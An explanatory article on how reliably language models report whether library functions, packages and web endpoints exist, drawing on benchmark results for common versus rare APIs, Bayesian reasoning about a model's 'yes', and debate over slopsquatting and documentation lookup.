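# Asking a language model whether a library function exists: how reliable the answer is for common, obscure and new APIs

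## Four ways to ask a model about a library function

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, including computer code. Programmers use these models to look up functions as well as to write code. They describe a job and ask which function does it, or they type a name they half remember and ask whether it exists. Some assistants check documentation or run a line of code before they reply. A model without those tools relies on the numerical weights set during training, and its reply can be equally fluent whether the function is widely used or doesn't exist. How far to trust the reply depends on how well known the library is, how new the function is, and how the question is asked.

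### A function and its address

A library is a body of reusable code that other programs can call, such as NumPy, which Python programmers use for arithmetic on arrays and matrices. A function is a single callable operation inside a library. For instance, the function `numpy.linalg.qr` takes a matrix and returns two others, Q and R, whose product is the original. Its inputs, or parameters, are the matrix `a` and an optional `mode`, which sets the form of the output. The functions, classes and parameters that a library offers to other programs make up its API (application programming interface), though programmers also use "an API" to mean one callable function.

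The dotted string `numpy.linalg.qr` is the function's fully qualified name. *Pop Quiz! Do Pre-trained Code Models Possess Knowledge of Correct API Names?* (Zhuo, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes such a name as a path down a tree, here from the root `numpy` through the module `linalg` (short for linear algebra) to the leaf `qr`. SciPy, a separate library for scientific computing, has its own `scipy.linalg.qr`, so a model can give the right function name but the wrong library.

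Developers publish a library as a package, which programmers install by name from a registry, a public store of packages. The main registries are PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust, where packages are called crates. For example, the command `pip install numpy` fetches NumPy from PyPI. In Python, "package" can also mean the thing that a program imports, and the two names can differ. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* gives the example of the image library Pillow, which programmers install as `Pillow` but import with `import PIL`. The question "is there a package called PIL?" is therefore ambiguous unless it's clear whether the name is for an install command or an import statement.

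Whether a function exists also depends on the library's version. According to its release notes, NumPy 2.6, still unreleased in December 2026, will add `numpy.top_k`, which returns the largest or smallest k values of an array. It will also remove the option `mode='full'` from `numpy.linalg.qr`, which has been deprecated since version 1.8. For now, `numpy.top_k` exists in NumPy's development version but not in the latest release. A model can only guess about a function that first appeared in public after its training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data.

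### Four requests and their errors

Suppose a programmer wants the LU decomposition of a matrix, which splits it into a lower and an upper triangular factor. SciPy has a function for this, `scipy.linalg.lu`. NumPy's *Linear algebra* lists about thirty functions under `numpy.linalg`, including `qr`, `svd` and `cholesky`, but describes LU decomposition as something that SciPy has and NumPy lacks. The name `numpy.linalg.lu` is therefore plausible, but the function doesn't exist. The name can come up in a conversation with a model in four ways.

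| What the programmer does | Example | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a job and asks for the function's name | "Which function computes an LU decomposition?" | A nonexistent name, or a real function that does another job |
| Gives a name and asks whether it exists | "Does `numpy.linalg.lu` exist?" | "Yes" to a nonexistent name, or "no" to a real one |
| Asks for code that uses a name, taking it to be real | "Use `numpy.linalg.lu` to factor this matrix." | Code that uses a nonexistent name, or a refusal to use a real one |
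| Asks for code and mentions no function | "Solve these equations for a hundred different right-hand sides." | A nonexistent name anywhere in the code |

These four ways of asking require different things of the model, but people often group their errors together as hallucination and quote an error rate from one as though it applied to another.

When the programmer describes a task, the model has to supply a function name, and it may name a real function that doesn't do the task. For example, `numpy.linalg.cholesky` exists and returns a triangular factor, but it is the wrong choice for a general matrix because only certain matrices have a Cholesky decomposition. Checking that the function exists won't catch this mistake. A test can also mark correct answers wrong if its answer key lists only one of several valid functions. Both `numpy.linalg.qr` and `scipy.linalg.qr`, for instance, compute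 a QR factorization.

When a programmer asks about a function or package by name, a model can make two kinds of error. A false confirmation affirms that a nonexistent function or package exists, or proceeds as though it did. A false denial asserts that a real one does not exist. "I'm not sure" is neither, although it may not help much. A false denial typically wastes some of the programmer's time, because they write something the library already contains. The training cutoff is one cause of false denials. Once NumPy 2.6 is out, a model with older training data may well deny that `numpy.top_k` exists. A false confirmation can do much more harm, especially when someone then tries to install a package by that name.

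A user can ask for code that uses a particular name without asking whether it exists. The model then has to raise the question itself, even though the request implies that the name is real. Researchers test for this by planting an invented name in an otherwise ordinary task. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) includes a prompt to add the Rust crate `serde_ultra`, which nobody has published, and use it to convert data to JSON. The researchers count code that imports the crate as a hallucination. They count a response as a refusal, the result they want, if it points out the problem and uses the real crate `serde` instead.

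The study counts a response as a hallucination if it warns that the crate may not exist but then writes the code anyway. That seems defensible, since the programmer can still copy the bad import, but someone who thinks a warning is enough would arrive at lower figures, because these hedged answers made up 19% of all the hallucinations in the study. The study also tested for wrongful refusals, using solvable versions of the tasks, and found only 1 in 1,547 responses. Not all of the solvable tasks depend on a package name, so this is not quite a rate of false denial, but it does suggest that models' acceptance of planted names is not the result of a fine trade-off against refusing real ones.

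In the remaining case, the programmer requests code for some other purpose and the model introduces the function name itself. *Importing Phantoms* (2025), a paper on invented package names, makes the same distinction. It calls a hallucination "induced" when the prompt contains the fictional name and "natural" when the model introduces it. The paper also counts a package as hallucinated if it was first registered after the model's training cutoff, because the model cannot have learned the name from that package. The match is then either a coincidence or a result of slopsquatting, in which an attacker registers names that models tend to invent and waits for someone to install them. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) treats slopsquatting as a successor to older tricks with misspelled package names.

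Generated code can contain invented names that nobody asked about, alongside every other kind of bug, so anyone counting those names needs a way to tell them apart. Dasu and colleagues propose asking, as a thought experiment, whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it refers to. The debugger could fix an off-by-one error in a sorting routine, because the algorithm is real and only a boundary is wrong. It couldn't repair an import of `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` that way, because no such module exists.

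Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, use Python's own errors as a cruder test. A program that imports a nonexistent library stops with a "module not found" error. A nonexistent function gives an attribute error or an import error, and a nonexistent parameter, such as `numpy.linalg.qr(a, pivoting=True)`, gives a type error. The researchers tested six models, most from before 2025, on three collections of programming tasks that call for libraries, and found nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses. The range is wide partly because the models and tasks differ so much. The figures also include more than invented names, because the researchers' definition covers passing data of the wrong type to a real function.

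### Why a plausible name is easy to compose

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over what might come next. A function's full name is several tokens long, and in one of Zhuo and colleagues' examples `linalg` itself splits into `lin` and `alg`. NumPy has no `numpy.linalg.lu`, because its developers leave LU to SciPy, but each piece of that name is likely to follow the pieces before it. Library naming conventions make the name easier to produce. SciPy has `scipy.linalg.qr` and `scipy.linalg.lu`, and NumPy has `numpy.linalg.qr`, so anyone completing the pattern would write `numpy.linalg.lu`. The function's absence can't be inferred from the mathematics or the naming scheme.

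A model can mix real and invented names in one answer. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When asked for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, a European weather-forecasting centre, the model included `cffi` and `iris`, which exist, and `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`, which do not exist as Python packages, though nothing in their spelling shows this.

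There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect the text that a model generates with its ability to answer a yes-or-no question: is this string valid? They consider a model straight after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to imitate a large body of text, and turn it into a classifier. A string counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. They then prove that

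$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an erroneous string, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of strings that the classifier gets wrong in an even mix of valid and erroneous ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous plausible strings, and δ measures miscalibration, which the researchers argue is small after pretraining. If δ is small and erroneous strings vastly outnumber valid ones, the last two terms are close to zero, and the model's generation error rate is at least about twice its misclassification rate.

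Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues' standard example is birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Function names are less arbitrary, so that bound does not carry over directly, but a function in an obscure library whose name occurs only once or twice in all public code poses much the same problem. The theorem also applies to what a pretrained model generates, not to how a finished assistant answers "does this exist?". Later training could teach the assistant to admit doubt. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often does not, because most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise the score but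 never lower it.

### How much a "yes" is worth

Suppose a model answers "yes" to 95% of the real names that programmers put to it and to 20% of the invented ones. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. They look fairly good, and it is tempting to conclude that a "yes" is right about 95% of the time. That does not follow. The worth of a "yes" depends also on the base rate, the share of real names among those that people ask about. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

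$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{yes}) = \frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{real})\,P(\text{real})}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{real})\,P(\text{real}) + P(\text{yes}\mid\text{invented})\,P(\text{invented})}$$

If 95% of the names a programmer asks about from a famous library are real, the numerator is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Invented names add 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01 to the denominator, so the result is 0.9025 / 0.9125, or about 99%.

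If someone asks about half-remembered names in an obscure library, and only 30% of them are real, a "yes" becomes less reliable even though the model is as accurate as before on both real and invented names. Correct "yes" answers make up 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 of all answers, and false ones make up 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. About 67% of "yes" answers are therefore correct (0.285 / 0.425), and the other third are false confirmations.

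Finally, if the model confirms 85% of invented names instead of 20%, they contribute 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.595, and the chance that a confirmed name is real falls to 0.285 / 0.880, or about 32%. The programmer started with a 30% chance that the name was real, so the model's answer has added almost no information. Rates this high do occur, at least when the request takes the name for granted. The largest models in Dasu and colleagues' study wrote code for nonexistent npm packages and Rust crates 85% of the time.

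| Share of names that are real | "Yes" to real names | "Yes" to invented names | A "yes" is right | A "no" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 20% | 99% | 46% |
| 30% | 95% | 20% | 67% | 97% |
| 30% | 95% | 85% | 32% | 88% |

The last column comes from applying the same rule to the answer "no". For the famous library, a "no" is wrong slightly more often than it is right, because so few of the names asked about are invented. A programmer who gets a "no" there should check again before giving up on the function.

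The calculation is shorter with odds. A "yes" multiplies the odds that a name is real by the model's confirmation rate for real names divided by its confirmation rate for nonexistent ones. This ratio is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 for the better model and 0.95 / 0.85, about 1.12, for the worse one. If a model confirmed every name, the ratio would be 1 and its "yes" would carry no information, even though it would never deny a real function.

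The example holds the two confirmation rates fixed while the base rate changes. This probably makes the model look too reliable on the obscure library, where it is likely to remember the real names less well also. The example also shows why a test made up only of invented names can't establish how far to trust a "yes", since it measures only how often the model accepts invented names. Measuring how often it confirms real names takes a separate test, and the base rate depends on where the programmer's list came from. Nearly all names from a colleague's working code are real, which may not be true of names suggested by another model.

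## The main views on whether the answer can be trusted

People who use or study these models disagree about how strongly a "yes" suggests that a function exists, and about whether that matters when there are other ways to check. Some programmers recommend asking freely, because running the code immediately exposes an invented function. Some researchers think a model's acceptance of an unfamiliar name is almost no evidence that the function exists. Others think the model's own uncertainty shows when to trust its answer. There is also a case for checking the documentation or the installed library instead, and using the model only to search. These views overlap, and some researchers hold two of them.

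### Run the code and see

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thinks invented methods (functions attached to objects) and libraries are the least harmful kind of hallucination. His article, *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, responds to programmers who lost confidence in language models after a model invented one. Running the code produces an error, and the programmer can fix the line or paste the error back into the model. Coding agents, which write and run code in a loop, often fix the mistake on their own. False statements in prose produce no error, so a reader has to be suspicious enough to check them. Willison worries about code that runs without an error but does the wrong thing.

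If Willison is right, the reliability of the model's answer hardly matters. A programmer who asks for an LU function and gets the nonexistent `numpy.linalg.lu` loses perhaps a minute. He suggests that people who see a lot of invented names try another model, paste a few dozen lines of example code into the prompt, or choose older libraries, which models are more likely to use correctly.

Chris Krycho, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”*, accepts most of this but reaches the opposite conclusion. Krycho argues that a tool that gets something as basic as a function's existence wrong will get subtler things wrong too, so losing confidence in it is the right reaction. The strength of that inference depends on how closely visible errors correlate with hidden ones. An invented name may only mean that the library is obscure, and a model can be bad at arbitrary facts but good at program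 logic. Krycho's warning therefore seems stronger for other code that uses the same library than for the model's code in general.

A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of Willison's post raised a more damaging objection, that the argument works for methods but not for libraries. When Python reports a missing module, the natural response is to install it. If an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and nothing looks wrong. Willison's post had counted invented libraries among the harmless errors. Six weeks later, Willison (2025) posted a definition of slopsquatting on the same site. *Slopsquatting*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, describes a case in which code from a ChatGPT agent failed when the testers ran it. The agent's suggested fix introduced the danger, because it was to install a package that didn't exist on PyPI.

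Another commenter pointed out that in less popular languages and frameworks, a programmer can't immediately tell whether a method is missing because the model invented it or because of a missing dependency or the wrong version. The error is therefore harder to diagnose where the model's recall is likely to be worst. Running the code as a check also has two limits that don't depend on popularity. Python raises an attribute error only when execution reaches the faulty line, so a test run can miss an invented function in a rarely used branch. And if the model wrongly says a function doesn't exist, it gives the programmer no code to run that would reveal the mistake.

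### A model's word is no evidence for an unfamiliar name

Dasu and colleagues argue that larger models learn to recognise what is impossible but not what doesn't exist. A plausible reason is that textbooks explain at length why no program can solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), but no text says that nobody has published a crate called `serde_ultra`. To learn that, a model would need a nearly complete list of existing crates, which changes every day.

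The researchers' most striking example is DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model they tested, which went along with all 22 requests involving nonexistent npm packages and Rust crates. A detailed answer isn't evidence that a package exists either. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, attributed an invented npm package to Microsoft and documented its options. The researchers note that naming a vendor removes the reader's reason to check the registry.

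Other work also suggests that using a larger model helps little. In a small study in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025), four older models tested on a Huawei project invented few of their calls to public libraries but most of their calls to the project's own functions, and the larger models did only marginally better. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reports that five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 invented package names about as often as the commercial models of 2024. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less often than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

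Still, "no evidence" is too strong if taken literally, because it would be true only of a model that confirms invented names as often as real ones. MiniMax-M3 did much better than the other models on plausible invented names and reasoned the longest before answering, so something besides size may help. Dasu and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, and neither they nor *The Range Shrinks* covered the strongest models of late 2026.

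### The model's uncertainty shows when to trust it

A bare "yes" omits the probability that the model gave it, and a "yes" at 0.55 should count for less than one at 0.99. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed models a question with a proposed answer and measured the probability that the models gave to "True". They tested whether these probabilities were calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the answers rated at 0.7 were correct. The largest models were well calibrated on true/false questions in a suitable format, and calibration generally improved with size.

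The researchers also found that as models grew, their ability to judge answers improved faster than their ability to produce them. If this also holds for function names, a model that invents a name while writing code might reject that name when asked about it later.

Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, apply the idea to calls to cloud services. They define the model's confidence in a call as the lowest probability among the tokens of the API's name:

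$$c = \min_i \; p(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the name. The minimum is better than the average because one bad token makes the name wrong. Suppose a model writes `numpy.linalg.lu` with probabilities of 0.99 for `numpy`, 0.98 for `linalg` and 0.35 for `lu`. The average is 0.77, which hides the doubt about `lu`, while the minimum is 0.35. Jain and colleagues found that calls with higher confidence were more often valid, across several models from 2024 or earlier.

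*Beyond "What to Retrieve"* (2026) used an uncertainty score to flag APIs that a search had wrongly retrieved for a coding task. The score was higher for a wrong API than for a right one about three times in four, compared with one in two by chance. That is good enough to help decide which APIs to check first, but not to replace checking. The test was small and covered retrieved APIs, not names recalled from memory.

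Kadavath and colleagues report several limits to their result. Models were poorly calibrated when they judged their own answers without worked examples in the prompt. They also avoided the option "none of the above", which suggests they may fail to say when a function doesn't exist. Models with further training as assistants looked badly calibrated until the researchers rescaled their probabilities.

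The wrong answers in the true/false tests were chosen at random from the other options of a multiple-choice question. Models found their own wrong answers harder to judge, presumably because they already rated them as plausible, and a wrong function name such as `numpy.linalg.lu` is that sort of answer. Chat users also usually see only phrases like "I believe so", which may not match the model's probabilities.

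### Ask the documentation

Whether a function exists is on record and usually easy to look up. PyPI shows whether a project exists under a given name. On a machine with NumPy installed, the Python expression `hasattr(numpy.linalg, "lu")` returns `False`, and running it takes less time than asking a model. Checking directly works equally well for famous, obscure and newly released functions. A model can still help by turning a vague description into candidate names, choosing search terms and reading the results.

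Dasu and colleagues base this position on the failures they observed, and recommend checking package names against registries whatever the model's size. Jain and colleagues argue that human developers read the documentation when they are unsure of an API, so a model should too.

The results from Jain and colleagues also provide the best argument against supplying documentation every time. When they always supplied it, using a search that found the right entry only half the time, GPT-4o's rate of valid calls to common APIs fell by 39 percentage points, because the irrelevant text displaced knowledge the model already had. They therefore fetch documentation only if the model's first attempt uses a name missing from an index of known APIs, or if its confidence is low. This combines the two approaches by using uncertainty to trigger lookup.

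A name can be real but wrong for the task, as with `numpy.linalg.cholesky`. In Dasu and colleagues' study, MiniMax-M2.7 recommended the Python package `pywfm` for reading waveform files from an oscilloscope. The `pywfm` package on PyPI is actually for factorization machines, a machine-learning technique. A registry check would pass both this package and a malicious one that an attacker had registered under a name that a model had invented.

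### Common ground and apparent conflicts

All of these writers expect models to do well on popular libraries. Willison picks established ones partly for that reason, Jain and colleagues found far more valid calls for common APIs than for rare ones, and the Huawei study also supports this view. Dasu and colleagues are sceptical about plausible names that nobody has published, which is no reason to doubt a model's answer about `numpy.linalg.qr`. None of these writers recommends installing an unfamiliar package just because a model named it.

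Some of the disagreement arises because the two views address different situations, and each can be right about its own. Willison's argument is strongest for a method in a library that the programmer has already installed and is about to run. Dasu and colleagues are mostly concerned with packages that someone may install, where the first sign of trouble could be malware.

Kadavath and colleagues' optimism is also compatible with Dasu and colleagues' pessimism, because the first group asked models to judge an answer, while the second asked them to write code and judged the result. A model could give a low probability to "this package exists" and still write the import because the request called for it. This may have happened in Dasu and colleagues' study when models gave a warning along with the code. Dasu and colleagues suggest that tools should withhold code when the model states such a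 doubt, or ask whether the task is feasible before asking for the code.

The confidence measure from Jain and colleagues probably won't work for names planted in the prompt. In their tasks the model had to produce the name itself, so a low probability could be a sign that it didn't know the name. When the user has already typed `serde_ultra`, the model only needs to copy it, and each token is likely to get a high probability whether or not the crate exists.

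### Questions that would decide between them

Whether the answer can be trusted depends partly on how steeply a model's recall falls for obscure and new functions. If the decline is gentle, programmers could ask freely, since an occasional invented function would do little harm. If recall drops sharply outside the best-known libraries, looking functions up would be safer, and for functions newer than the training data there is no real alternative. But if the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy, programmers could look functions up only when confidence is low.

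**Can a model distinguish real names from invented ones when asked directly?** If it confirms real names much more often than invented ones, for obscure libraries as well as famous ones, that would support the view that its answers carry useful information. Nearly equal confirmation rates would support the view that they are worthless. The invented names should include some generated by models, since those are likely to be the hardest to reject.

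The wording of a request may affect the answer. Dasu and colleagues saw more fabrication when a prompt presented the task as routine work than when it read like a casual question, but each task appeared in only one wording, so the tasks themselves may explain the difference. If the same model accepts a made-up function inside a coding task but rejects it when asked neutrally, part of the problem is compliance, and asking first whether the function exists would help. If it accepts the function both times, rephrasing the question doesn't help and the sceptics are right.

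**How much harm do the errors do?** Willison's argument is stronger the more often an invented name causes an immediate, readable error. It is weaker if attackers regularly register such names, if agents install packages without review, or if programmers spend hours looking for a mistake in their own setup. False denials, in which the model says a real function doesn't exist, should be counted too, although a programmer may never notice one.

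**Does looking up documentation remove the errors?** If models given good documentation stop inventing names and use the real functions correctly, there is little reason to rely on their memory for anything unfamiliar. If they still choose the wrong function, Willison's advice to test the program applies whether or not they look up the documentation. If irrelevant documentation keeps causing wrong answers to questions that models had answered correctly from memory, a reliable measure of uncertainty would be valuable for deciding when to search.

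## Naming a function from a description, in well-known and obscure libraries

Models are much better at naming a function from a description when the function appears often in public code. In the most detailed test, from 2024, GPT-4o wrote a valid call for 94% of common cloud functions but only 39% of rare ones. A third of its failures on the rare functions had the right name but the wrong arguments, so it got the name right more than 39% of the time.

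### Filling in a missing piece of a name

Zhuo and colleagues tested a small part of this task in 2023. They took the full names of real Python functions, hid one token of each, and asked models to restore it. For example, they turned `numpy.linalg.multi_dot` into `numpy.___alg.multi_dot`, where the answer is `lin`. They also hid pieces of the matching import statement, `from numpy.linalg import multi_dot`. They took the names from GitHub projects used to train several of the models, because they wanted to test only names that the models had had a chance to learn. Their benchmark, PyINK, covers 79,754 functions from 8,294 libraries.

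The best models, versions of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, restored the token on their first guess 29% of the time for function calls and 31% for imports. They are tiny by current standards, with about 125 million weights, but their training included filling in hidden tokens. With fifty guesses, the best CodeBERT version found the right token 73% of the time.

GPT-3.5 is far larger but was not specially trained to fill gaps. On samples of 1,000 quizzes, its first guess was right for 16% of calls and 20% of imports. When the quiz began with an abbreviated import, such as `import numpy as np`, it got 27% and beat every other model. Its score evidently depended on the format, so 16% is a poor estimate of how many names it could recall.

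The wrong guesses were often plausible. In the quiz `win32___.QueryServiceStatusEx`, the best CodeBERT version gave the correct answer, `service`, a probability of 4%, `api` 59% and `gui` 25%. Both `win32api` and `win32gui` are real modules for programming Windows, but neither contains this function.

Zhuo and colleagues also put a short description in front of each quiz, such as "file directory check" for `os.path.isfile`. This improved the scores by only about 2%. They suspect the gain was small because other researchers had written the descriptions for sequences of several calls. A description also adds little when the quiz already shows most of the name. The result therefore doesn't show that models use descriptions poorly, and it is only weak evidence of how well they can name a function when a programmer gives them nothing but a description.

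CodeBERT restored 24% of the tokens in calls to libraries from its training data and 22% in calls to libraries outside it. GraphCodeBERT showed a larger drop on import statements, from 31% to 22%. The differences are probably small because the libraries share vocabulary. Of the 1,288 different tokens that were answers in the quizzes on unfamiliar libraries, 1,257 were also answers in the quizzes on familiar ones. Developers reuse the same words, so a model can often complete a name that was not in its training data, but it can also produce the name of a function that doesn't exist, such as `numpy.linalg.lu`.

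### Common and rare cloud functions

Jain and colleagues set models the full task in CloudAPIBench, a collection of 622 short Python problems. Each one requires a function from the libraries for controlling Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure, which rent out computing and storage. The prompt is an unfinished program that imports the library, sets up some variables and ends with a comment describing what the next line should do. The model has to write that line.

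The researchers wrote new problems instead of collecting existing code, which a model might have memorised. They had Claude 3 Sonnet turn each function's official description into a brief comment like those developers write, then corrected by hand any mistakes they noticed. A few comments fitted more than one function, so the researchers listed every acceptable answer they could find for those.

They estimated how familiar each function was by counting how often its name occurred in The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code for training models. They counted both calls and definitions, but only in files related to AWS or Azure. A function with 0 to 10 occurrences is low-frequency, one with 11 to 100 is medium, and one with 101 or more is high. Within each band they chose functions with varying numbers of required arguments, so that the rare functions would not be harder just because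 they needed more input.

Jain and colleagues built a stub for each function, which is an empty function with the same name and parameters as the real one. A call is valid if Python can match its arguments to the stub's parameters. For example, a stub of `numpy.linalg.qr` would accept `qr(a)` and `qr(a, mode='r')` but reject `qr()`, which lacks the matrix, and `qr(a, pivoting=True)`, which uses a nonexistent parameter. Unlike a character-by-character comparison with a reference answer, this method accepts correct calls that order their arguments differently. It doesn't check the arguments' values, so a valid call could still do the wrong thing.

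The table gives the percentage of valid calls for four of the twelve models. The last column is each model's score on HumanEval, a test of short, general Python problems.

| Model | High frequency | Medium frequency | Low frequency | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.66 | 78.67 | 38.58 | 90.20 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24 | 70.00 | 34.83 | 52.45 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78 | 57.33 | 24.72 | 44.15 |
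| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.02 | 22.67 | 5.24 | 32.13 |

For common functions, the choice of model made little difference. Even the small DeepSeekCoder-1.3B wrote a valid call nearly 80% of the time. The models differed most on medium-frequency functions, where GPT-4o scored more than three times as high as DeepSeekCoder-1.3B. A test that covers only common functions would therefore miss most of the benefit of a larger model.

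General programming ability was not much help with the rare functions. GPT-4o beat DeepSeekCoder-33B by 38 percentage points on HumanEval, but by only 4 points on low-frequency functions. The percentages imply 267 low-frequency problems, so a 4-point difference could easily be chance. GPT-4o's 55-point drop from common to rare functions is far too large to be chance.

The benchmark contains many more rare functions than ordinary work does, and its overall average is misleading for that reason. GPT-4o's average over all 622 problems was 66%. Suppose that 90% of the functions a programmer needs are high-frequency, 8% are medium and 2% are low. These shares are illustrative, but with them GPT-4o's expected rate is

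$$0.90 \times 93.66 + 0.08 \times 78.67 + 0.02 \times 38.58 \approx 91\%$$

A programmer who mostly uses well-known libraries would rarely see the model fail and would find it reliable, while someone who administers an unusual AWS service all day could reasonably conclude that the same model makes things up.

### Right name, wrong arguments

A failed call in CloudAPIBench doesn't always contain an invented name. The model may choose a real function that does another job, or it may choose the right function and give it arguments that don't fit. Jain and colleagues sorted the low-frequency failures into these groups for the largest model in each family. Their percentages refer to failures only. Converted to percentages of all the low-frequency problems, they look like this:

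| Model | Right function, valid call | Right function, wrong arguments | Wrong real function | Nonexistent function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.6 | 20.6 | 8.2 | 32.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 34.8 | 20.2 | 10.1 | 34.8 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 24.7 | 25.1 | 8.2 | 41.9 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 12.4 | 31.1 | 9.4 | 47.2 |

For a reader who only needs to know which function to look up, the relevant figure is the sum of the first two columns. GPT-4o named the right function for 59% of the rare problems, StarCoder2-15B for 50% and CodeGemma-7B for 43%. The models are closer together on this measure than on valid calls, where GPT-4o scored three times as high as CodeGemma-7B. Much of the better models' advantage on valid calls came from supplying the correct arguments.

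Another result from the same paper supports this reading. When Jain and colleagues gave a small model, StarCoder2-3B, the name of the right function, its rate of valid calls across the benchmark rose only from 42% to 53%, but adding the list of arguments raised it to 87%.

Still, GPT-4o answered 87 of the 267 rare problems, about a third, with a function that doesn't exist. These errors are the easiest to catch, because a programmer who looked up every name would discard all 87. Of the 180 names left, 158 would be the right function and 22 would be a real function that does something else. The programmer would have to read the documentation to find those 22, though some of them may be acceptable answers that the researchers failed to list.

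### Listing the methods of a Java class

A programmer new to a library may ask a model to list what the library offers. Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating API-oriented Code Generation in Large Language Models*, tested this on version 8 of Java's standard library with a framework called AutoAPIEval. The library has 2,397 classes (a class bundles data with the methods that work on it). For each class, they asked the model ten times for up to five useful methods, with their parameters and the type of value each returns, and compared the answers with the official documentation.

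Of the methods that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) listed for Java's standard library, 58.1% were not in the documentation. The rates were higher for two small open models, at 82.9% for DeepSeek Coder and 84.1% for MagiCoder. Java's standard library is one of the most widely used in the world, so these figures seem to contradict the good results for common functions in CloudAPIBench.

Strict marking is part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues accepted a method only if its name, parameters and return type all matched. For the class `Hashtable`, MagiCoder merged two methods called `remove`, one that takes a single object and another that returns true or false, into one method that does both. About a fifth of ChatGPT's errors had a correct name but the wrong parameters or return type. About 45% of all the methods it listed had names that don't exist.

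The wording of the prompt also encouraged invention. Many Java classes define fewer than five methods of their own and inherit the rest from a more general class. Inherited methods were excluded, so a model that listed a real one probably got no credit. The limit was "at most" five methods, but ChatGPT listed 4.8 per class on average. A model that stopped after two correct methods would have had a much lower error rate. When a programmer asks for a list of a certain length, the last items deserve more suspicion than a single answer to a specific question.

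The classes also varied greatly in popularity, which Wu and colleagues measured by the number of GitHub projects that import a class's package. The average was about 50,000 projects for ChatGPT's correct answers and about 17,000 for its incorrect ones. Packages with more users had lower error rates, with a correlation of −0.43. But being part of a famous library evidently doesn't make a function well known. The AWS library for Python, for example, is very popular but contains many functions that hardly anyone calls.

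Across ten runs of the same question, the correct methods ChatGPT listed each appeared in 45% of runs on average, and the incorrect ones in 20%. An answer that changes each time may therefore be wrong, although a model can also repeat the same mistake.

Wu and colleagues then asked for a working example of each method that the models had listed correctly. ChatGPT's examples failed to compile, stopped with an error or left out the method 39% of the time. Popularity mattered less here (correlation −0.26). Some of these programs failed for reasons unrelated to the model's recall, such as a missing file or network connection.

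### Addresses instead of function names

Many online services have no library for the programmer's language, or have one the programmer prefers not to use. The program then sends a request to a web address. An endpoint, which is the combination of that address and a request type (such as GET to read data or POST to send it), takes the place of a function name. Endpoints are harder for models to reproduce than function names, partly because addresses are longer and partly because a request can carry several separate lists of arguments.

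*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces WAPIIBench, a benchmark of 395 tasks, one for every endpoint of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. A typical task is to create a calendar with a given name and time zone. The model completes a JavaScript program from memory, and the researchers intercept the program's request before it reaches the service and compare it with the correct request and the service's official specification.

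GPT-4o solved 60% of the tasks. The best open model, Code Llama 70B, solved 30%, and several others produced no working code because they could not continue the unfinished program properly. Among the open models whose code ran, between 14% and 39% of the addresses did not exist, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

As with the cloud functions, models chose the right endpoint (the address a request is sent to) more often than they wrote the whole request correctly. Of GPT-4o's programs that ran, 78% used the correct endpoint. When the researchers supplied the endpoint and left only the arguments to fill in, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 60% to 77%, but Code Llama's rose only from 30% to 40%. Even with the right endpoint, Code Llama still failed most of the tasks it had failed without it.

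WAPIIBench covers every endpoint of its four services, including rarely used ones. A follow-up paper, *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026), added 28 tasks based on requests in real GitHub projects. The open models averaged 47% on these, compared with 13% on the original tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to the popularity of the requests, since code that people write in practice is more likely to resemble the training data.

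Familiarity with the endpoints seems a plausible explanation, but the new tasks also come from different services and include more of the surrounding program, and some need no arguments beyond those in the address. If familiarity were the whole explanation, the share of nonexistent endpoints should also have fallen, but it hardly changed, at 31% for the original tasks and 29% for the new ones. With only 28 tasks, it's hard to tell whether familiarity explains the difference.

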